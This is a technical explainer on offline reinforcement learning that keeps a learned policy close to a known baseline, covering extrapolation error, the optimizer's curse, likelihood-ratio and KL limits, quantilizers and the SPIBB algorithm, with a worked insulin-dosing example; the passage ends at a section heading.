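# Holding a learned policy to a known baseline as a safety measure in offline reinforcement learning

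## What is learned from past records, and what is a baseline?

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning a decision rule, or *policy*, from records of past decisions and their results, without trying out new decisions. The policy covers sequences in which each decision changes the situation for the next. Hospitals, courts and similar institutions keep large archives of such decisions and already have an acceptable way of making them. One proposed safeguard lets the learned policy depart from this existing practice, the *baseline*, only by a limited amount or only where the records support the change.

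### A dosing decision repeated every hour

Patients often have high blood glucose after heart surgery, whether or not they have diabetes, and intensive-care staff treat it with insulin. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which is associated with infection, kidney injury and death. Too much pushes it below 70 mg/dL (hypoglycaemia), which can disturb the heart's rhythm, harm the brain or kill. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) treated the first day after surgery as a series of hourly dosing decisions and used the records of 5,228 patients to learn a policy for making them.

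The *state* is the description of the patient at the start of the hour. Desman and colleagues described it with more than 70 features, including past glucose readings, body mass index and the need for a ventilator. The *action* is the insulin dose for the coming hour. A policy gives, for every state, either one dose or a probability for each possible dose. Each hour has a *reward*, a number that scores the result.

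Suppose an hour with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL scores 1, an hour above that range scores 0, and an hour below it scores −5. A patient's glucose is 220 mg/dL. A large dose of insulin brings it into range for two hours, but the insulin keeps working and glucose falls below 70 in the third. A smaller dose leaves glucose too high for the first hour and in range for the next two. The large dose scores higher in the first hour (1 versus 0) but lower over all three (−3 versus 2).

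To compare whole sequences, the method adds up the rewards and shrinks later ones by a *discount factor*, written γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 the large dose scores 1 + 0.9 − 5 × 0.81 = −2.15, and the smaller one 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The *value* of a policy is the expected size of this discounted sum when decisions follow the policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting from state s.

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and then following the policy. It equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q of the next state and action. Most learning methods use this equation to estimate Q for one hour from their own estimate of Q for the next.

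*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form of reinforcement learning as a loop in which the system acts with its latest policy, observes the result, updates the policy and acts again. Early policies are bad, and the system finds this out by using them. Levine and colleagues consider deploying a partially trained policy to treat patients "out of the question". Slow feedback is another obstacle. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may take several years to appear and a bad update could stay in use all that time.

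Offline learning replaces the loop with a fixed list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that produced the list is the *behaviour policy*; in the insulin example, it is whatever the clinicians did. To beat the behaviour policy, a learned policy has to act differently in some states, so the method has to estimate what would have happened if a patient had received a different dose. These estimates can be misleading even with a large archive if, for example, sicker patients got different doses for reasons nobody recorded (*confounding*).

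Levine and colleagues use a result from imitation learning to show how a fixed set of records limits a learner. In this result, an oracle labels every recorded state with the best action, and a policy trained on those labels errs with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over H decisions, the best possible bound on the policy's expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner can also collect new states under its own policy and have them labelled, the bound grows only with Hε. For 24 hourly dosing decisions and ε of 1%, these terms are 5.76 and 0.24. The bounds differ because one wrong dose can put the patient in a condition that the records hardly contain, where the 1% error rate no longer applies and further mistakes follow.

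### Support, extrapolation error and the pull of overestimates

The *support* of a set of records is the state-action pairs that appear in it often enough to learn from. This is stricter than the definition in probability theory, which includes anything with a probability above zero, because a dose that two patients in ten thousand received teaches little more than one that nobody received. Whether a dose has support depends on the patient's state, so six units may be routine at a glucose of 250 and almost unheard of at 90. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) traces bias in value estimates both to pairs that are missing from the data and to pairs that are only weakly represented in it.

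A neural network returns a value for any input, including an unsupported dose. *For SALE* (2023) calls that value "effectively a guess" when the pair is missing from the data. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* and attributed it to three related causes. The data may lack the pair, they may contain it too few times to show how the patient's state tends to change afterwards, or the training procedure may weight common pairs so heavily that the fit is poor on the pairs the new policy would choose. Because the estimate for each hour builds on the estimate for the next, an error at hour ten also distorts the estimates for hours nine, eight and seven.

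The experiments used a simulated one-legged hopping robot and a standard algorithm of the time. In one, two copies of the algorithm learned simultaneously from identical data, but only one copy chose the actions that generated the data. The other copy performed far worse in every trial. In another experiment, the algorithm learned from a million transitions recorded from a trained expert. It soon drifted to actions unlike the expert's, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn the task. These results may not carry over to medical patients, or to algorithms with safeguards, which this one lacked. But the second experiment shows that learning can fail even when the recorded behaviour is good.

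Extrapolation error need not be optimistic in itself, but taking the maximum of several estimates introduces optimism. Smith and Winkler (2006) worked out this effect for one-off choices in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and each is estimated independently with normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54, even though each estimate is unbiased, so a person who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. With three options, the figure is 0.85. If one standard deviation corresponds to two hours of good glucose control, the estimate for the best-looking of ten untested doses will be too high by about three hours on average.

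Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these figures and gives a short proof that also covers unequal options. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, while its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error on the truly best option. That error averages zero, so the expected disappointment cannot be negative.

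The problem is worse when the baseline action's value is well known and the values of the alternatives are guesses. Suppose that clinicians have given one dose so often that its value, 0, is known almost exactly. Nine untried doses have the same true value, but their estimates have independent standard normal errors. The familiar dose ranks first only if all nine estimates fall below zero, which happens once in 512 times. Even if each untried dose is truly worse by one standard deviation of the error, at least one will still outrank the familiar dose about 79% of the time.

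This problem is smaller when the options really differ by a lot, because the highest estimate is then more likely to belong to the best option. Errors that the options share also cancel when they are compared, and estimates for neighbouring doses probably share much of their error. A system that learns by trial can correct an overrated action by taking it, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues stress that a system learning offline cannot make this correction.

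In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the effect can be in a realistic problem. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no assignment could raise employment above random placement. A common procedure, which uses predictive models both to choose assignments and to score them, still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Their theoretical examples show that false gains can appear even with accurate models, randomised historical data and separate samples for choosing and scoring, because flexible models make systematic errors where data are sparse. Of the 55 *Management Science* papers they surveyed, 53 relied on such model-based scoring. Placement is a single decision, so the 60% does not include the overestimation that would accumulate from hour to hour during a hospital stay.

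### Four kinds of baseline

Holding the new policy near a baseline is an attempt to keep it from choosing actions for their high estimated values when the past records contain too little data to support those estimates. How this works in practice depends on the form of the baseline.

The simplest baseline is a written deterministic rule. Many hospitals dose insulin by a sliding scale, a chart that prescribes the same dose for every patient with the same glucose reading. Such a rule puts probability 1 on one action and 0 on all others, and anyone can check what it prescribes. But if staff always follow it, the records contain no other actions to compare it with. An established rule may also be a poor one. Desman and colleagues describe sliding scales as potentially both ineffective and dangerous.

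The baseline can be an earlier controller implemented in software. For insulin dosing, this might be a PID controller, which computes the dose from the current deviation from target, the accumulated past deviation and the rate of change. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* lists PID control among the comparators for reinforcement learning in type 1 diabetes. Laroche and colleagues consider a policy that engineers trained in a simulator before running it in the real environment, or a dialogue system that experts designed by hand. Anyone with the code can compute the controller's action, or its action probabilities, for any state, including states that never occurred.

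Most medical archives reflect the mixed practice of many professionals. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* that physicians typically adjust insulin by combining clinical guidance with their own experience, which varies from one physician to another. If half the physicians on a ward would give a certain patient two units and half would give six, the policy estimated from their pooled records gives each dose with probability one half, although no physician chooses at random. The value of this policy is an average over good and bad practitioners, so a learned policy can match it and still do worse than the best of them. But disagreement among clinicians is useful to the learner because it puts more than one dose into the records for similar patients.

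Nobody has written that pooled policy down, so methods that need its probabilities fit a model to the recorded decisions and use the model as the baseline. Fujimoto and colleagues train a generative model to propose actions like those in the data. Wang and colleagues train their policy partly to reproduce clinicians' doses, to keep it within a reasonable range. A fitted baseline has its own errors, which are largest in the rare states where a safeguard matters most. It can also merge distinct habits into one. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that one widely used penalty, on the squared distance from recorded actions, amounts to anchoring the policy to their average. On the ward just described, that average is four units, a dose none of the physicians would have given.

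The baseline and the behaviour policy are often the same, but they can differ. For example, a hospital may use its official chart as the baseline even though its records come from nurses and doctors who regularly overrode the chart.

### Four meanings of "worst outcome"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term". The worst outcome that a baseline is supposed to limit is also ambiguous, and can mean at least four different things.

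One risk is an *unlucky dataset*. The archive is a sample, and a different year's patients under the same clinicians would have produced a different learned policy. To see how badly a policy can perform when its dataset is unlucky, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random datasets, trained a policy on each and measured each policy's true performance. A hospital has only one archive and cannot tell from those records alone whether it is an unlucky one.

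The learned policy may have an *average below the baseline*, meaning that its value, averaged over patients and chance, is lower than that of existing practice. Safe policy improvement combines this concern with the previous one by seeking a policy that, with high probability, is at most a small margin worse than the baseline.

A policy can improve the average outcome while harming some patients. If a new insulin policy gives 90% of patients one more hour with blood glucose in range and the other 10% five fewer hours, the mean rises by 0.4 hours. The policy's overall value does not reveal this *harm to a subgroup or individual*. Desman and colleagues looked for it by sex, race and diabetic status, and in every group the time in range was highest when the clinicians' dose matched the policy's recommendation. This is reassuring about those groups, though only as an association in past records,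 and it does not rule out harm to individual patients or to groups that were not examined separately.

Finally, a policy might take a *single catastrophic action*, such as giving a tenfold overdose. If this happens once in 100,000 patient-hours, it barely changes any average, so a guarantee about the policy's value might permit it. A cap on the dose would prevent it.

### Distance between policies and the average of the worst cases

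Three measures recur in attempts to limit these outcomes. Two of them compare policies. For example, given a choice between a low and a high dose, the baseline might give the high dose to 10% of patients in some state, while the new policy might give it to 30%.

*Total variation distance* is half the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. Here it is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, which means that the two policies can agree on at most 80 patients in 100. Without the halving, the sum is the L1 distance. Laroche and colleagues use the L1 distance to bound the error in their estimated probabilities of the next state, not to compare policies.

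*KL divergence* is the average, over actions drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the baseline's. In the example it is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), or about 0.15. Swapping the two policies gives about 0.12, so authors need to state which direction they use. KL divergence is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that the baseline never takes, even when the total variation distance is small. For example, if the baseline never gives the high dose and the new policy gives it to one patient in a hundred, the total variation distance is 0.01.

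*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average result over the worst stated percentage of cases. Suppose that the low dose always scores 0, while the high dose scores 1 in 95 cases out of 100 and −19 in the other five. Both average 0, but the 5% CVaR is 0 for the low dose and −19 for the high one. What CVaR measures depends on what the cases are. Laroche and colleagues report the mean of the worst 1% of training runs, each on a fresh dataset, which measures exposure to unlucky data. The same statistic over patients would measure how the worst-off individuals fare under one fixed policy. A policy can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

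## Why would staying close to a baseline limit harm?

The case for keeping a learned policy close to a baseline rests on four claims. People have already seen what the baseline does. Value estimates are more reliable for policies that resemble the recorded ones. A small change in decisions changes value only slightly. Disasters that are rare under the baseline stay rare under a policy close enough to it. Each claim needs its own assumption, and one claim can be false while the others are true.

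### People have seen what the baseline does

A hospital that has dosed insulin by the same chart for years can estimate the chart's value without a model, by averaging the discounted rewards that its own patients obtained. This average has sampling error but no extrapolation error. The hospital can also use its records to put an upper limit on the rate of a harm it has never seen, which it could not do for a policy that has never treated a patient. If none of 5,000 patients had a seizure, the true rate is probably below 6 in 10,000, because at any higher rate the probability of seeing no seizures in 5,000 patients would be less than 5%.

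The claim assumes that the baseline produced the records, which is false where staff often override the official chart. It also assumes that the records include the harms that matter, but intensive-care records may omit harms that appear after discharge.

Knowing how a baseline performs is different from knowing its action probabilities. Laroche and colleagues assume the probabilities are known, while some competing methods rely on knowing the performance. A pooled medical archive supplies only the performance, and a newly written software controller supplies only the probabilities.

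### Estimates are more reliable near the data

If a new policy agrees with the recorded one on 95 decisions in 100, the records show what tends to follow most of its choices. Restricting the options also weakens the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, reducing the options from ten to three lowered the expected disappointment from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.85. If each of the three remaining options also has four times as much data, the standard errors halve and the expected disappointment falls to about 0.43 on the original scale.

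This claim requires the two policies to reach similar states as well as choose similar actions, but one early change of dose can lead to different states for the rest of the stay. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) bounds this effect using the share of time each policy spends in each state, with later hours discounted by a factor γ. The total variation distance between the two policies' shares is at most γ/(1−γ) times the average distance between their decisions. For γ = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a 1% average difference in decisions can move up to 19% of the discounted time into other states, and a 5% difference can move up to 95%. These are worst cases, in which one different dose changes the whole course of the illness. The shift is much smaller if glucose returns to its usual path a few hours after a slightly different dose.

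A policy that stays close to the baseline on average may also have no data to support the decisions where it differs. The 5% of decisions that differ could all be doses that nobody has ever given, so some methods let the policy depart further from the baseline for state-action pairs with more data.

### A small change in decisions has a small effect on value

The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which taking it once, and then returning to the baseline, beats following the baseline throughout: adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), with both values computed for the baseline. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a formula that connects these single departures to the value of a whole new policy. It is now known as the *performance difference lemma*:

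V(new) − V(baseline) = E[adv(s, a)] / (1−γ).

The expectation is over the states the new policy visits, with later ones discounted, and the actions it takes there. The formula amounts to replacing the baseline's decisions with the new policy's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the value by the advantage of the new action. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the sum of the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + ….

A bound follows in three steps:

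1. In every state, the baseline's own advantages average to zero, because V is the average of Q over the baseline's actions. The new policy's average advantage in a state therefore equals the sum, over actions, of its probability minus the baseline's, times the advantage.
2. Let A be the largest advantage in absolute size. The sum is then at most A times the L1 distance between the two policies, which is twice their total variation distance. If that distance is at most ε in every state, the average advantage lies between −2εA and 2εA.
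3. This holds in every state, so it also holds on average over whichever states the new policy visits. Dividing by 1−γ gives

|V(new) − V(baseline)| ≤ 2εA/(1−γ).

If ε = 0.05, A = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the bound is 2 × 0.05 × 0.2/0.05 = 0.4. If each hour scores between 0 and 1, values run from 0 to 20, so the new policy's value can differ from the baseline's by at most 2% of that range, however bad the learner's estimates are. For comparison, Kakade and Langford cite a standard result showing that a policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated value can lose up to 2γe/(1−γ), where e is the largest error in the estimated value of any state. With e = 0.2, the loss can reach 7.6.

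The bound limits gains as much as losses. If the best possible policy is worth 3 more than the baseline, a policy held within ε = 0.05 misses at least 2.6 of that improvement. Halving ε halves both limits. The bound does not imply that a gain is more likely than a loss, so any reason to expect improvement has to come from the value estimates.

The weak point is A, which has to cover every action the new policy might take, including untried doses. If we know only that hourly scores lie between 0 and 1, an advantage could be as large as 20, which makes the bound 40, twice the width of the whole scale. A useful bound requires knowing, from pharmacology or because the software caps the dose, that no single available action is much worse than the baseline.

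Kakade and Langford wanted guaranteed improvement, which is harder than limited loss. Their method, *conservative policy iteration*, follows the new policy with probability α at each decision and the old one otherwise. For small α, the expected gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible loss from reaching different states grows with α². A small enough step therefore improves the policy if the new actions have a positive average advantage, m, in the states the old policy visits. The guaranteed improvement is at least

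(α/(1−γ)) × (m − 2αγA/(1−γ(1−α))).

With m = 0.05 and A and γ as before, this is positive only if α is below about 0.75%, or one decision in 130. The guarantee also requires a good estimate of m. Kakade and Langford estimated m by repeatedly restarting the real system and sampling from it, which an offline learner cannot do. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) points out that neither their method nor the extension by Metelli and colleagues had a version that kept the guarantee at every step when using approximate value functions, such as neural networks.

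### Rare disasters stay rare

A bound on average value can miss rare catastrophes. A limit on *likelihood ratios* addresses them directly.

The probability of one patient's entire stay, including every state and every dose, is the product of the policy's probabilities of choosing those doses and the patient's probabilities of responding as they did. When we divide the stay's probability under the new policy by its probability under the baseline, the response probabilities cancel. This leaves the product, over all decisions, of the new policy's probability for the dose divided by the baseline's.

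Suppose no course of events is more than M times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline. A disaster is a set of such courses, so its total probability is also at most M times its baseline value. If M = 10, a seizure that occurs in one patient in 10,000 under the baseline occurs in at most one in 1,000 under the new policy. The argument uses no value estimates, and it covers every kind of disaster, including those nobody has thought of.

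M applies to the whole course of treatment, and the ratios allowed at each decision multiply. If no dose may become more than 1.1 times as likely as under the baseline, the ratio can reach 1.1²⁴, or about 9.8, over a day of hourly decisions. Over 50 decisions it can reach 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and the one-in-10,000 seizure could then affect 1.2% of patients. Keeping M at 10 over 50 decisions requires a limit of about 1.047 per decision. A disaster can become 117 times as likely only if it requires a long run of doses that are all more likely under the new policy. A disaster that depends on one dose, in a state that earlier doses do not affect, becomes at most 1.1 times as likely.

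Total variation distance gives no comparable protection. If the baseline gives a tenfold overdose once in 100,000 decisions, a policy at a distance of 0.05 can give it in 5% of decisions, about 5,000 times as often. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy maximising value under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that look optimal. If extrapolation error makes the overdose look optimal, its probability can rise by the full 0.05.

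Cohen and colleagues prefer a limit on KL divergence, arguing that very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the baseline then remain very unlikely. Events that are impossible under the baseline stay impossible as long as the divergence is finite. For events that are merely rare, the protection depends heavily on the size of the limit, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the baseline's probabilities and does not cap the ratio itself. A total divergence of 0.5 allows an event's probability to rise from one in 10,000 under the baseline to about one in 12, while a total of 0.01 allows about one in 270. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to count the divergence over the whole sequence and not per step, since a small amount at each step can add up to a large total.

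### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the likelihood-ratio idea into a decision rule in 2015. Her *quantilizer* ranks actions by estimated value, keeps the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the baseline's probability, and draws one of them at random in proportion to the baseline's probabilities.

Suppose clinicians give a certain kind of patient two units of insulin in 30% of cases, four in 50%, six in 15% and eight in 5%, and larger doses have higher estimated value. With q = 0.2, the quantilizer keeps the six-unit and eight-unit doses, which make up the top 20%. It gives eight units with probability 0.05/0.2 = 25% and six with probability 75%. A rule that maximises estimated value among these four doses would always give eight. If 60 units were also an option and had a higher estimated value,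 the maximiser would give 60, but the quantilizer never would, because the clinicians never do.

A q-quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the baseline does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announces Taylor's work, explains that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most ten times the baseline's, and from a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If eight units seriously harms one recipient in 50, and the reward does not measure that harm, the baseline seriously harms 0.1% of these patients, the quantilizer 0.5% and the maximiser 2%.

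Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of value. If the hidden cost averages k under the baseline, the quantilizer's true expected value is at least its estimated value minus k/q. The hidden cost can be an unrecorded side effect or the amount by which the estimate is too high, so the result also applies to extrapolation error. With k = 0.1, moving from imitation (q = 1) to q = 0.2 raises the possible hidden cost from 0.1 to 0.5. In the worst case, the move improves true value only if estimated value rises by more than 0.4. Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher estimated value with the same worst-case limit on cost. Any rule that makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as under the baseline would exceed that limit if all the hidden cost came from that action.

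This guarantee holds only if hidden effects are costs, or at least if hidden benefits have a known limit. Suppose clinicians choose two treatments equally often, one with an unrecorded benefit of 10 and the other with an unrecorded harm of 10, so the baseline's average hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that ranks the harmful treatment higher will always choose it and cause a hidden harm of 10, although it has only doubled that treatment's probability. Carey shows that when hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

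Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, while its true score depended on moving forward and staying up. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations achieved better true scores than reward maximisers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task to meet the guarantee's conditions. Because each method had five training runs and the quantilizers were only approximate, the experiment is better evidence that the method avoids the worst results of maximisation than that it improves on the demonstrators.

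Repeated decisions are a problem here too. A 0.1-quantilizer that acts separately every hour has a worst-case factor of 100 after two hours and 1,000 after three. One solution is to treat a policy for the entire stay as a single choice, as Carey's theory does. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for sequences of decisions, with the unknown cost as a penalty in the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

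### Limiting a defined cost

The main alternative is to define a measure of harm and limit it directly. A hospital might count the hours each patient spends with glucose below 70 mg/dL and accept only policies with an expected total of at most 0.1 hours per patient. This allows large departures from current practice when they do not cause low glucose. The limit can also be set below the number of hypoglycaemic hours that the baseline produces, whereas a likelihood-ratio limit allows existing harms to continue and even increase.

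But limiting harm explicitly requires someone to define it. Insulin also lowers potassium in the blood, and a severe drop can disturb the heart's rhythm. If the designers forgot potassium, a limit on low glucose offers no protection against this. Clinicians keep the problem rare by checking potassium before large doses, and a policy with a small M inherits most of that protection even if the programmers never hear about potassium. Carey gives the general reason that designers find it hard to write a function that includes everything they want, and much of their intent stays implicit. A comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* concludes that quantilization suits cases where a safe policy is easy to specify but the true cost function is not.

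An explicit limit also depends on estimates. The expected number of hypoglycaemic hours under a new policy is estimated from the same records as its expected reward, and extrapolation error can make an untried dose look harmless as easily as effective. By contrast, the likelihood ratio can be calculated from the two policies' probabilities alone. A hospital can combine the approaches by setting explicit limits on doses and hypoglycaemia, which it understands, and using closeness to the baseline for harms it has not listed.

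### What the argument presupposes

All of these bounds are relative to the baseline, so the baseline has to be acceptable. If a sliding scale causes dangerous hypoglycaemia in 4% of patients, a policy with M = 2 may cause it in up to 8%. The baseline must be acceptable for each group of patients as well as on average. The calculation must also use the real baseline, and a model trained to imitate that baseline from records may not match it.

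The environment must also stay the same. The response probabilities cancelled in the likelihood ratio only because patients respond to a given dose the same way under both policies. If the hospital switches to a faster-acting insulin, familiar doses can become dangerous, even if the policy copies the old chart perfectly.

Finally, the harm has to be rare under the baseline. A limit of M does not constrain an event whose baseline probability exceeds 1/M, because M times that probability is more than 1. With the factor of 117 from 50 decisions, this applies to any event that already happens to more than about 0.9% of patients. Death in intensive care is often more common than that, so a likelihood-ratio limit of this size would not rule out a policy under which every patient dies.

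## How can an algorithm depart from the baseline only where data suffice?

The criterion for safe policy improvement has two settings, a margin ζ and a failure probability δ:

P[V(new) ≥ V(baseline) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a hospital tolerates a loss of up to 0.1 and a 5% risk of a larger one. The 5% is the chance of getting an archive that leads to a larger loss, not a share of patients. The baseline always meets the criterion, so a useful method must also look for the policy with the highest value among those that meet it.

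### Comparing two policies under every plausible model

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, turned this aim into an optimisation problem. From the records they estimate the probability of each next state after each state-action pair. They give each estimate an error limit e(s, a), which is smaller for pairs with more data. Any set of probabilities within these limits (in L1 distance) is a plausible model of how patients respond, and with high probability the true one is among them. The method then solves

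max over policies π, min over plausible models m, of V(π, m) − V(baseline, m).

The baseline scores 0 under every model, so the maximum cannot be negative. If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline.

The comparison always evaluates both policies under the same model. An older, much stricter test compares the new policy's worst case with the baseline's best case. Suppose the new policy is worth 6 and the baseline 5 if patients respond weakly to insulin, while the new policy is worth 10 and the baseline 9 if they respond strongly. The new policy is better by 1 either way, but the older test compares 6 with 9 and rejects the new policy. It would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because 5 is less than 9.

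The best policy may have to randomise. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, one action beats the baseline by 1 under one model and ties with it under another, while a second action ties under the first model and wins by 1 under the second. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

Petrik and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size. The problem is NP-hard even if the new policy is fixed and the only task is to find the model in which it does worst relative to the baseline. Finding the worst model for a single policy is easy, because in each state that model shifts as much probability as the limits allow towards the worst next states. When two policies are compared, a bad next state lowers both values. Whether it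 widens the gap depends on how often each policy reaches it, which depends on the model's probabilities everywhere else.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly. V(baseline, m) is then the same under every model, so the method only has to maximise the new policy's worst-case value. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm makes this assumption by setting e(s, a) to zero for the baseline's actions. The assumption is reasonable for a sliding scale that a hospital has followed for years. Laroche and colleagues object that it removes all protection when the baseline gives every action some probability, because every error limit is then zero.

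### SPIBB step by step

Laroche and colleagues gave up on the exact optimum and restricted the set of policies instead. Their algorithm is called *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*, or SPIBB. It needs the records, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N, and works as follows:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. Estimate its average reward and the probabilities of the next states from those occurrences.
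2. Mark every pair with fewer than N occurrences as rare.
3. Start from the baseline, and use the estimated model to calculate the value Q(s, a) of each action.
4. In each state, give every rare action exactly its baseline probability. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest Q.
5. Recalculate Q for the resulting policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

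Laroche and colleagues prove that this converges to the best policy in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on rare pairs. Rare actions still affect the value estimates, weighted by their baseline probabilities. So even if the value of a dose that two patients received is greatly overestimated, the learned policy cannot choose that dose more often than the baseline does.

States that include continuous measurements, such as glucose, hardly ever repeat exactly. For such problems, Laroche and colleagues replace the count with a *pseudo-count*, which adds up how similar the current state is to each recorded state in which the same action was taken. The result depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

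### One state worked through

For example, a state might have three possible doses and a threshold of N = 20. The records come from staff who used the third dose less often than the baseline prescribes.

| | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Times recorded | 200 | 40 | 3 |
| Estimated value | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| SPIBB probability | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
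| Unconstrained choice | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dose 3 is rare, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 0.1 and assigns the other 0.9 to dose 2, which has the higher estimate of the two well-recorded doses. A learner without the restriction always gives dose 3, based on three patients.

Suppose the estimates for doses 1 and 2 are correct. The true value of each policy then depends on what dose 3 is really worth:

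| | Dose 3 is worth −1 | Dose 3 is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.365 | 0.555 |
| SPIBB | 0.395 | 0.585 |
| Unconstrained choice | −1 | 0.9 |

SPIBB gains 0.03 over the baseline in both cases, because the gain comes entirely from moving 0.6 of the probability to a dose that is better by 0.05. It avoids a severe loss in the first case and misses an improvement of 0.315 in the second. If these are the only two possibilities, the unconstrained choice has the higher expected value whenever the chance of the bad case is below about 18%. SPIBB rules out that choice however unlikely the bad case is, because it does not take that probability into account.

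The gain of 0.03 is not certain either. If individual results have a standard deviation of 0.5, two equally good doses with 200 and 40 records would show a difference of at least 0.05 in favour of dose 2 about 28% of the time. If dose 2 is really worth 0.45, SPIBB loses 0.03. A threshold of 20 excludes the least reliable estimates, but the remaining ones are still subject to sampling error.

SPIBB's policy is not close to the baseline under the distances described earlier, with a total variation distance of 0.6 in this state. SPIBB can give every patient a dose that the baseline gives to 1% of them, if the records contain that dose often enough. It therefore does not limit likelihood ratios, and it offers little protection against harms that the reward doesn't measure. It also keeps giving 10% of patients dose 3, even if that dose is harmful, because the baseline does.

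### How many records the guarantee needs

Laroche and colleagues' safety theorem requires that the baseline produced the records, which is not true of the state just described. Under that condition, SPIBB meets the criterion with

ζ = (4Vmax/(1−γ)) × √((2/N) ln(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ)) − estimated gain.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Vmax is the largest absolute value a policy can have. The estimated gain is the new policy's value minus the baseline's, both calculated in the estimated model. The square root bounds the error in the estimated probabilities for any state-action pair recorded at least N times. The factor in front converts that error into a loss of value.

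The size of this bound matters more than its form. Take 25 states, 4 actions, Vmax = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, which match the dimensions and discount factor of a small grid that Laroche and colleagues used as a test problem. The logarithm is then ln(200 × 2²⁵/0.05), or about 25.6. An earlier condition, which Laroche and colleagues derive from the work of Petrik and colleagues, lets a learner optimise freely if every pair has at least

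8Vmax²/(ζ²(1−γ)²) × 25.6

records. For ζ = 0.1 this is 320,000 × 25.6, or about 8.2 million records for each of the 100 pairs.

With SPIBB, only the state-action pairs where the policy changes must meet the data threshold. But its theorem has a larger constant. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) points out that solving the theorem for N and ignoring the estimated gain replaces the 8 with 32. The threshold for ζ = 0.1 is then about 32.8 million.

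The thresholds in Laroche and colleagues' experiments were roughly 5 to 20. At N = 20, the theorem gives ζ = 128 minus the estimated gain. Values between −1 and 1 differ by at most 2, so this guarantee would hold for any policy, even the worst. The bound becomes informative only above about 82,000 records per changed pair.

The required count is large partly because the horizon is long. The count grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), which is 20 here, so the horizon multiplies it by 400. The term 2^|S| also raises the count, contributing 17.3 of the 25.6 in the logarithm. This term appears because the proof allows any state to follow any other.

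The theorem still shows how the error depends on the data. Quadrupling N halves the model-error term, and pairs below the threshold do not add to it. But at N = 20 the theorem cannot certify a policy. The evidence for safety at such thresholds comes from simulations, in which the worst 1% of SPIBB's training runs mostly stayed at or above the baseline. In practice someone has to tune N, and a hospital cannot do so by trying the resulting policies on patients.

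### Capping rare actions, or giving them a budget

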